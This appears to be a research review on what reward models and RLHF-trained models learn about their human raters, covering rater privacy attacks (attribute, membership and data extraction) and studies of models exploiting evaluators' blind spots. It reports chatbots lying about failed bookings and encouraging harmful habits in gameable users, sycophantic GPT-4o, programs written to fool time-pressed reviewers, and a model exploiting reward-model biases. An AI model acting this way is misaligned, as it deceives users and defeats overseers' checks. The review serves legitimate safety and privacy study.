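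No real rater assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. In one of their examples, four features of a program matter: whether it has a security hole, whether it has a syntax error, how simple it is, and whether it does its job. Raters score four programs, one of which has a security hole that they miss. Because they believe none of the programs has a hole, their scores are consistent with any value they might place on security holes, including a large positive one.

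A fifth program, with a security hole that the raters notice, removes the ambiguity. Suppose they give 5 points to the working program whose hole they miss and 1 point to an otherwise identical program whose hole they notice. A hole must then be worth −4 points to them. But the learner needs information about which hole they noticed. Without it, the learner has no explanation for why two working programs with security holes received different scores.

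Nobody has a list of what every rater believes about every program. Lang and Forré propose to approximate one with a capable language model, whose internal representations would serve as the features. A copy of the model, prompted or trained to think like a typical evaluator, would stand in for what raters believe. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, since such a prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the facts. They have not tested it. The system would also have to contain a description of evaluators' blind spots in order to correct for them, which is an awkward side effect.

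### Learning the bias from behaviour

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could instead work out people's biases from their behaviour. They used simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these simulated people were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network had to learn how they planned, and then infer the rewards from their moves.

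Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the network needed some extra assumption. In one version it received the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. In another it received none, but began as an imitation of a perfect planner and then learned the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward an agent would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards:

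| Method | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the bias, with some true rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assume people make random errors of a standard form | 79.7% |
| Assume people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Learn the bias with no extra assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias did better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural planner was only approximate, which lowered performance. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the available reward and the neural versions about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues judged this loss to be much larger than the benefit of learning biases. These were toy problems with no real people, and better planners would shrink the loss.

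The version with no extra assumption predicted behaviour best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner.

### Predicting approval and recognising error

Predicting which answers raters will approve is easier than separating their values from their mistakes, because the labels show approval directly. In the example of the missing check, a model can predict that the shorter program will win 73 per cent of the time without determining why raters prefer it. Such predictions are also enough for training to produce a policy that exploits raters' errors.

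To recognise that an approved answer exploits an error, one must also know that the answer has a fault and that the raters would mind the fault if they knew of it. Knowledge of the fault must come from a source other than the raters who missed it, such as an attack on the program or a specialist's review.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a training problem where this difference matters. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

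At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Both give the same answers in every training case, so the data doesn't favour either. But when a plan involves tampering with the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

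The human simulator and the direct translator score equally well only if every label is correct. When the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better. More labels from the same people would add more mistakes. Changes to the training target have not clearly solved the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider consistent with the video.

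A human simulator, unlike a policy that merely writes short programs, represents its evaluators, since it contains a working model of how they reach conclusions. But it can predict a mistaken judgment without marking it as mistaken. To mark the mistake, the system would have to compare the simulated judgment with what the predictor's information implies about the diamond.

A pretrained language model may already be able to make this comparison. If its training text covered attacks on software, it may be able to find the missing check. If that text also covered what people expect from the software they use, the model has reason to infer that raters would mind that the check is missing. Feedback then only has to show that these raters approve the program anyway.

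## What preference labels reveal about individual raters and groups of raters

A rater who likes short answers, or who finds a crude joke harmless, may share that taste with other people of the same age, background or politics. Someone with enough of the rater's labels might therefore be able to infer facts the rater never disclosed. Privacy researchers call this attribute inference, and they studied it in film ratings years before studying it in feedback for language models.

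### Gender from film ratings

Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012), in *BlurMe*, inferred people's gender from their film ratings alone. They used MovieLens, a public dataset with about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), in *BlUrM(or)e*, rebuilt the attack, which has three steps:

- Write each user as a row of numbers with one entry per film. The entry is the user's rating from 1 to 5, or 0 if the user did not rate the film.
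- Take the users who have disclosed their gender and fit a logistic regression. This gives every film a weight and turns the weighted sum of a user's ratings into a probability that the user is a man.
- Apply the same weights to a user whose gender is unknown.

The original attack predicted gender correctly for 80.2 per cent of users. Guessing "man" every time would have been right for 71.7 per cent, because 4,331 of the 6,040 users were men, so the ratings cut the errors by about 30 per cent. Gender had an entropy of 0.86 bits among these users, and an error rate of 19.8 per cent leaves at most 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the ratings carried at least 0.14 bits about gender. Strucks and colleagues got 76 per cent in their own version, or 81 per cent after they rescaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1.

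Much of the information came from which films people had rated. A classifier that used only the list of rated films, without the scores, had an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random man as more likely to be a man than a random woman) of 0.81, against 0.85 for the logistic regression and 0.5 for guessing. Preference labels mostly lack this information because a paid rater usually judges whatever the developer assigns. But whoever assigns the items can choose revealing ones. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) designed an attack in which a recommender asks users to rate films chosen to reveal their private attributes.

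How much preference data reveals also depends on what the preferences are about. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) found that film ratings still follow gender stereotypes closely enough to reveal users' gender. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) compared MovieLens with a music-listening dataset, where gender was already hard to infer before anyone tried to hide it.

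Patterns in a person's ratings are harder to hide than they seem. Weinsberg and colleagues added fictitious ratings for films typical of the other gender, increasing the number of ratings in each profile by 10 per cent. The accuracy of gender predictions fell to 2.5 per cent. But as Strucks and colleagues point out, an attacker who knew about the added ratings could reverse every prediction and be right 97.5 per cent of the time.

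### The imputation objection

In the film attack, the attacker starts with the target's own ratings. An outsider who has only a model trained on people's data has less to work with, and may learn less from the model than it seems. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) examined attackers who know most of a person's record, have access to a model trained on it, and want to fill in one missing field. A typical attack tries each possible value and picks the one that makes the model most confident of the correct output.

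Since the 1970s, statisticians have filled in missing fields without any such model, using a method called imputation. They predict the missing value from the known ones, using correlations in other people's records. Jayaraman and Evans therefore propose comparing two attackers, one with the model and some records from the same population, and the other with only the same records. Only the amount by which the first attacker does better counts as something the model revealed.

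Most published attacks failed this test. When the missing field was race in US census data, always guessing the most common value was right 78 per cent of the time, imputation was right 82 per cent of the time, and the best attack, which itself included imputation, was right 83 per cent of the time.

The result changed when the attacker knew little about the population. In one experiment, attackers picked the 100 hospital patients they thought most likely to be Hispanic, from a population that was about 28 per cent Hispanic. The table gives the share they got right.

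| Records the attacker already had | No model | Could query the model | Could inspect the model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The attacker in the last column looked for the ten neurons whose activity best tracked the ethnicity field. With 50 records, imputation did no better than chance, while this attack was right half the time. The model mostly revealed a fact about the population, which put people at risk whether or not their own records were in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans still count this as a privacy harm because it lets a stranger make better guesses about individuals.

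The objection applies to raters as well. If an observer knows that a contractor is a 30-year-old graduate in Manila, surveys already support some guess about the contractor's politics, and the labels reveal only what they add to that guess. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about how opinions vary with age, education and country, so it probably resembles the attacker with 5,000 records more than the one with 50. Feedback adds little to what the model has already learned about these correlations, but it could still reveal how a particular team of raters differs from what they predict.

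### Placing a person with a few comparisons

A personalised reward model predicts what one particular person would prefer, so it has to infer something about that person from a few labels. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a short list of numbers, z, to the Bradley–Terry formula to represent whatever makes one rater's preferences differ from another's:

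P(rater prefers A to B, given z) = e^r(A, z) / (e^r(A, z) + e^r(B, z))

Nobody tells the system what z is. A second network, the encoder, reads several comparisons by the same rater and produces a probability distribution over z. The two networks are trained together to maximise

average log P(rater's choice, given z) − KL(distribution of z after reading the rater's comparisons ‖ default distribution of z)

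The first term favours values of z that help predict the rater's other choices. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder for moving far from a default distribution shared by all raters. Its average, in bits, is an upper limit on how much information z holds about the comparisons given to the encoder.

The only extra information the method needs is a record of which labels came from the same person, so it works without demographic data. Poddar and colleagues report that raters with opposed preferences ended up in separate regions of z, and that on language tasks the resulting reward models beat earlier ones by 10 to 25 per cent.

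Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's preferences are mixtures of the same few ingredients. The reward that user i gives to answer y to prompt x is

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

The base functions φ are the same for everyone, and only the weights λ vary by user. The base functions come from a dataset in which several identified users judge the same prompts. A new user then answers a series of questions, each chosen because the user's earlier answers leave their preference on it especially uncertain. An ordinary logistic regression on these answers estimates the user's weights.

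With simulated users, five answers were enough to predict preferences better than a standard reward model did. Ten to 20 answers were enough to estimate the weights. In a test with real people, the personalised responses won 67 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4o's default responses.

Ten choices between two answers carry at most ten bits of information, so they can only match a user to a type the model has already learned from other people's labels. Identifying one of the 40 or so contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT takes only about 5.3 bits. A dozen well-chosen comparisons could therefore, in principle, show which contractor labelled a batch, if the contractors had distinct tastes and answered consistently.

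A person's weights show where they stand among other users, but do not by themselves reveal age or politics. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the weights are not unique, because any reversible remixing of the base functions gives exactly the same predictions if everyone's weights change to compensate. So a weight of 0.8 on the third function has no meaning on its own. To connect the weights to politics, an attacker would need some users whose politics were already known, just as the film attack needed users who had disclosed their gender. With such users, the weights could become sensitive data. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training* argues the same about recommenders, where the numbers representing a user may reveal private facts even if the user's raw history is hidden.

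### Demographic groups and personal habits

Several studies have found that labels differ on average between demographic groups, most clearly when the text is about one of those groups. But a group's average can be a poor guide to how an individual member labels, and inferring one from the other is an error known as the ecological fallacy. For example, even if white raters are more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, many of them may not do so.

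In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual labels. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 American raters on whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline model had a separate output layer for each rater. A second version added a layer shared by all raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. For a third, they kept the second version's structure but shuffled raters among the groups at random.

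Models with real groups did no better than models with random ones. On women's labels, for instance, the baseline scored 62.2, the version with real gender groups 62.3 and the version with random groups 62.4, on a scale to 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. None of the differences between models was statistically significant, so a person's group added nothing measurable once a model had examples of that person's own labels.

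In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, fitted with the kind of output layer that reward models use. The data came from 2,614 raters who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Along with the text, some versions of the model received the rater's age, gender, race and education, some received a number identifying the rater, some received both, and some received neither.

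For new texts judged by raters in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions a little, and a rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number brought no further gain. Neither helped with raters outside the training data. If the model had learned how older women judge politeness, for example, it should have done better on older women outside that data.

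The small gain from demographics came from the model using rare profiles to identify individual raters. The gain was largest for raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent gain for raters with a common combination.

A third study seems to contradict this. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted how offensive individual raters would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, using the same collection of toxicity labels as the 2023 experiment. These were their average errors:

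| What the model knew besides the text | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| Identifying number | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Answers to a survey about online experiences | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographics helped the model predict ratings here, but identifying numbers did not. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model made poor use of bare numbers, which may be part of the reason. An earlier model with a different design, trained on the same data, had an error of 0.61 with identifying numbers and demographics, compared with 0.80 for theirs. The name-tag effect may also have contributed. Fewer than 9 per cent of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one rater, so a full profile nearly always pointed to one person. Single facts were much less useful. A model given only a rater's gender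 had an error of 1.0, worse than with no information about the rater. The most useful single fact was the rater's opinion on whether toxic posts were a problem, not a demographic category.

These experiments predict labels from facts about people, whereas an attacker wants to infer facts about people from their labels. Mutual information is symmetric, so for any given text, the label carries exactly as much information about the rater's group as the group carries about the label. A single label therefore reveals little about a rater's demographics if demographics barely help to predict labels.

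Many labels from one person might reveal more about which group the person belongs to than a single label does, depending on how people within a group differ. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 55 per cent of judgments in the first are strict, against 45 per cent in the second. If each judgment is independent and has the group's probability of being strict, an observer who counts strict judgments can name the person's group correctly 67 per cent of the time after 20 labels, and about 90 per cent of the time after 166, the average number of ratings per user in MovieLens. But suppose each person is always strict or always lenient, and strict people make up 55 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second. Then the first label reveals the person's habit, so later labels add nothing and the observer's accuracy stays at 55 per cent.

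Additional film ratings probably reveal more about a rater's gender, because film taste consists of many separate likes and dislikes, each slightly related to gender. Additional toxicity labels may reveal more about the individual rater but hardly anything more about the rater's group.

Consistent labeling doesn't necessarily reflect a rater's values either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both could label consistently, and their labels would reveal how they understood the instructions.

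### What is left after pooling

Developers usually train one reward model on all raters' labels, without identifying who gave them. Suppose half the raters choose formal answers 88 per cent of the time and the other half choose them 12 per cent of the time. Together they choose formal answers in 50 per cent of comparisons, as raters with no preference would. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the result as a generic reward that satisfies neither kind of user.

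The same thing happens with unequal camps. If 70 per cent of the raters favour formality that strongly and 30 per cent oppose it just as strongly, the team picks the formal answer about 65 per cent of the time. A team in which everybody mildly preferred formality, by 0.63 points of reward, would pick it just as often. If each comparison has one label and nothing links the labels of the same rater, no amount of data can distinguish the two teams. Labels grouped by rater would distinguish them quickly, because the same people in the split team would keep choosing formal answers.

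Pooling raters' labels removes most of what they could reveal about individuals, unless something else in the data links a rater's labels together, such as prompts in the rater's own style. The InstructGPT experiment is consistent with this. Its reward models were only 2.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors whose labels they were trained on than those of new contractors. Jayaraman and Evans recommend a very similar comparison.

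Pooled labels still reflect the raters' average leaning, which depends on who the raters are. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier work in which majority labels matched the opinions of white raters better than those of Black raters, who were underrepresented among the people hired. Poddar and colleagues cite a finding that a pooled reward model can follow a weak majority preference even when doing so would severely disadvantage a minority.

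An outsider could try to infer the make-up of the team by comparing a model's opinions with opinion surveys. This would be property inference, since its target is a fact about the group. The inference is risky because the opinions may come from pretraining text or the developer's instructions, and because the average label depends on careless raters as well as thoughtful ones. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the mean moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, so an outsider who took the original mean for the team's considered opinion would have been far off.

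The spread of opinion within a group is also easily lost. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that chat models asked to answer as a member of a demographic group put most of their probability on a single answer. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that training on examples of individual behaviour could preserve this variety. Developers would also need to keep a record of which rater gave each label, which pooling discards.

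### Testing whether a comparison was in the training data

Membership inference asks whether a developer trained a model on a particular record. For preference data, the record is a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice between them. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, test for such a record by comparing the trained policy π with a reference model, such as the version from before preference training. For prompt x and answer y, they compute

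ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

and subtract the ratio for the rejected answer from the ratio for the chosen one. A large difference suggests that the comparison was in the training data.

Direct preference optimisation should be easy to attack in this way, because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons to widen this kind of gap. With a separate reward model, the policy learns only from scores on its own answers. Feng and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument that, under simplifying assumptions, direct preference optimisation fits the particular answers in its dataset more closely and that small datasets carry a higher risk.

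Their experiments compared it with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B as AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

| What the attacker tests for | Direct preference optimisation | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
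| Chosen answer, Stack Exchange | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Rejected answer, Stack Exchange | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Whole comparison, Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Whole comparison, film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The policy trained by reinforcement learning had the lower risk and also received the higher average reward on the Stack Exchange questions.

The film reviews were safer because the task was easy. The preferred review was always the more positive one, and Mistral-7B told the two apart with over 90 per cent accuracy after training on a fifth of the data. A model that has learned the general rule gains little from memorising examples. GPT-2, a much smaller model, was more exposed on the same task, with a score of 0.77.

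The attack has a practical limit, since it needs a reference model. An attacker can realistically get one when the developer starts from an open model, and a model of a different size from the same family can replace the original. Attackers who used the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA as the reference for the 7-billion-parameter version, or the reverse, still scored 0.86 to 0.88 on Stack Exchange comparisons.

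A successful attack shows that a comparison was in the data, but not who made it. The Stack Exchange preferences came from votes on a public website, so no single rater produced them. To learn something about a contractor, an attacker would also need to know which comparisons that contractor had judged. The near-chance results for reinforcement learning apply only to the policy. The reward model trains on the comparisons directly, so a developer who publishes it may give attackers a better target.

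### Extracting the text behind the training

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovers training text the attacker does not have. In later training, chat models learn that special markers separate the user's words from the model's. The researchers gave open models only the part of this format that comes before a user's message. The models then wrote a user's question and often an answer, and many of these closely matched real training examples.

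Generated text can closely resemble training data in ways that only a suitable measure detects. One generated exercise was a multiple-choice sum with the same question and correct answer as a training example, but four different wrong options. Comparing the two character by character gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for counting text as memorised. Comparing their meaning, using numerical representations of the texts, gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what an attacker can extract.

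The recovered text was good enough to train on. Researchers generated about 930,000 examples from the open model OLMo 2 and trained a smaller version on them instead of the original demonstrations. On most tests, it performed about as well as one trained on the originals, but it was clearly worse at following precise instructions (50 per cent against 66).

Reinforcement learning also left traces of its prompts. The reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training questions word for word, and the probability of some questions rose from about 10^−11 before training to 10^−5 after. This surprised the researchers because the algorithm rewards good answers and does not train the model to write the questions. The finding is compatible with a limit of one bit per episode, because that limit applies to what the model learns about the reward function, while the prompt affects the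 weights separately as an input to every update.

The experiments recovered questions and answers but did not test whether raters' choices could also be recovered. If a rater wrote a prompt, as some did for InstructGPT and Llama 2, extracting it would reveal the rater's own words. The method does not work directly on closed models such as ChatGPT, because their providers insert the markers themselves, but a user who found a way to imitate the markers might get around this.

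## What models learn about evaluators' blind spots from approval

Researchers have shown in several experiments that approval can teach a model to exploit its evaluators' errors. As with InstructGPT's hedging, it is often unclear whether the model only picked up a habit that gets approval or learned a fact about its evaluators, such as that they never test a program on large numbers. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the evaluator, because only a model that has learned the fact can adapt to the change.

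### Users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on the approval of simulated users. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training. In most experiments, a second copy of the original model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.

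When every user rewarded bad answers, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give bad answers. In one setting, its booking tool always failed but users could not see the failure, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, it had a role like a therapist's and users asked it for permission to keep drinking or gambling, and it learned to encourage them.

Most real users would probably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some of their simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from a short profile at the start of the conversation, like one a chatbot might save from earlier chats. Gameable users' profiles listed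 traits such as following an authority's suggestions without question, while the other profiles described people who made their own decisions. Changing only those lines in a profile was enough to change the chatbot's reply.

A cue has to be strong to single out the 2 per cent of users who are gameable. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. The reply then raises expected approval only with users who are more likely than not to be gameable, so the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The traits could easily exceed that ratio, because the researchers had asked for them in every gameable user's profile and for the opposite in everyone else's.

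A profile that describes someone as gullible almost tells the model what to do. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other cues, with half the users gameable:

- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the gameable users faster than it had with the personality traits.
- **Faint hints in the user's message, with no profile.** The chatbot struggled to tell users apart when it replied only once, but had no trouble when it replied twice.
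- **Identical openings.** Only what users wrote later in the conversation could give them away. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of the others, as if it had judged about 78 per cent of users correctly.

The colour experiment separates feedback from the other routes especially well. Nothing in pretraining text suggests that people who like red reward bad advice, and the profile gave only the colour, so the model must have learned the link from the ratings. Learning which of the two colours to target takes one bit of information. The weaker cues might not work as well if few users were gameable. When half of them are, a cue that makes a user only slightly more likely to be gameable can be enough for the model to target that user.

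The chatbot treated users differently depending on whether they would approve of a harmful reply, so it had learned more than a uniform habit. But it may have learned only a rule about what to say to people who like red, without representing how they rate. An experimenter could test this by telling the trained chatbot that people who like blue now reward encouragement and people who like red no longer do. Only a model that represented how each group rates could switch targets. Williams and colleagues did not run this test, but they found that the chatbot's written reasoning sometimes gave the correct reason for treating users differently. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer.

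The experiment used no real people, so it shows what happens when a model is trained on feedback from gameable users, but not how common such users are. It also applies less directly to paid raters, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer and can exploit only errors that are common across the team. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who chat with the model, since their messages can reveal something about them.

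Standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem, as the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it did improve models' scores on the tests. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was worse at recognising.

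### A flattering update that passed its tests

Real users' approval had a similar effect at a much larger scale in the flattering version of ChatGPT. OpenAI released this version on 25 April 2025, as an update to its GPT-4o model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

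Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the influence of its main reward signal. OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who gives a thumbs up after one pleasant reply doesn't know what a month of such replies would be like.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company's offline evaluations also missed the problem and that its testers were told to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because a trial with users had gone well. That trial was poorly suited to catching the fault, since it relied on approval from the same kind of people whose approval had helped to cause it.

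The episode confirms that the problem also occurs with real users, but it gives little evidence of what GPT-4o had learned about them, because a general tendency to agree would have earned the same thumbs up. Stronger evidence would come from training two versions of the model that differed only in whether they used the thumbs signal, then checking whether the version that used it gave more flattery to the users most likely to reward it. OpenAI's explanation is a diagnosis made after the fact, not a controlled comparison of this kind.

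### Errors that raters have no time to find

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, from before and after reinforcement learning, without being told which version had produced them.

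The evaluators' own judgments were not used in training. For the reading task, rewards came from one of two reward models, one trained on public votes from a website that compares chatbots and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests available, because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

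| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. (The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.) The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier.

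Some of the trained model's incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although those tests were not used in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but 27 per cent of the benchmark's full set. The original model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

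Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests that people write. A habit of writing programs that handle easy cases could explain the result just as well, because training rewarded such programs and people under time pressure mostly check easy cases. An experimenter could test these explanations by telling the model that the next reviewer checks only very large inputs. If the model had learned to anticipate tests, its programs might start to handle large inputs and fail on small ones, whereas if it had learned only the habit, they would keep failing on the same kinds of inputs as before.

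Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, from earlier work in which it had detected planted faults almost perfectly (AUC 0.993). It did little better than chance on the wrong programs from their own model. The model may have had no internal state marking a program as one that only looked correct, or the probe may have been picking up the wrong signal.

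### What the missing passages explain

In December 2025, a group that had tried to build on this work published a critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The group found that during training on the reading task, the model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, although the passages averaged about 5,000. For nearly nine out of ten questions, that was too little to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so its scores could reflect how convincing an argument sounded but could hardly reflect whether the answer was right.

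The critics then repeated the experiment with the reward model based on public votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The reward also stopped rising while accuracy fell, as it had in the original experiment, where the fall was slight. When the critics cut the same text from the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy dropped back to around chance, but the original pattern did not return. The cuts therefore explain why the model failed to learn the task, but may not fully explain why the reward originally rose as accuracy fell.

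This rerun covered one of the three cases and involved no human evaluators. For the programming task, the critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The ICLR Blogposts article also includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long article either. They add that cutting text to length is common in training software.

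The reading results are best taken as evidence about graders who cannot see the text that would settle the question. A model trained by such graders can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, as the theory of raters who see only part of the work predicts. The results are weak evidence about ordinary training in which the reward model has the relevant text. The programming result is more reliable, and a further experiment supports it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

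### Errors that training never rewarded

In all these cases, the model exploited weaknesses that training had rewarded it for exploiting. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic separated learning about evaluators' errors from being rewarded for exploiting them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases of reward models, which supposedly favoured, for instance, recipes with chocolate, even where it made no sense, and answers that gave a country's population whenever they mentioned the country.

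Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 generated documents, including news stories and research abstracts, that presented the biases as the findings of an Oxford study. The documents made clear that users did not share these preferences. In a multiple-choice test on their contents, the average probability the model gave the correct answers rose from 42 to 90 per cent.

The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. The simulated reward model rewarded those 47 behaviours and neither rewarded nor penalised the other five. Two of the five supposed biases were preferences for colour words in Spanish answers and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The table shows how often the trained model exploited these five when it had the opportunity.

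| | No training to exploit biases | Trained to exploit the other 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Had not read the documents | 17% | 20% |
| Had read the documents | 20% | 45% |

Neither the documents nor the training had much effect alone. The documents described which behaviours reward models favour, but gave the model no particular reason to behave that way. Training gave it a reason, but the reward model ignored the five remaining biases, so its scores contained no information about them.

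The feedback only had to teach the model something like "do what reward models favour", and the model used what it had read to turn that into dozens of specific behaviours.

### Telling a habit from a belief about graders

Marks and colleagues distinguish a model that repeats what training rewarded from one that does whatever it believes reward models favour. To test for the difference, they gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as a preference for the word "riveting" or for blocks of computer code, and then asked about a different article. A model that acts on its beliefs about reward models should sometimes follow the new bias in its answer, while a model with only the trained habits has no reason to.

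A model might also copy any preference it had just read about. To control for this, the researchers used other versions of the article that attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English, and subtracted their average effect. The remaining effect was close to zero for the original model and for the model that had only read the documents, but it rose during the training to exploit biases. This is the clearest evidence among the studies described here that a model used a belief about its graders in a situation that training had not covered.

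Several details weaken the result. A manual check found a few demonstrations that exploited one of the five held-out biases, so the model may have learned a little from those. Marks and colleagues therefore ran another version without demonstrations, and the model still used the five biases more. But in that version, reinforcement learning could reward an answer that happened to combine a trained bias with a held-out one. The score on the news articles also rose somewhat in models that had never read the documents, though less on average, and the researchers are not sure why.

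The demonstrations also differed from ordinary approval. An earlier version of the model had written them after being told to maximise its score from the reward model, so they may have encouraged the trained model to think about maximising that score. And the documents stated each bias plainly, whereas what a real model has read about graders is scattered and often contradictory.

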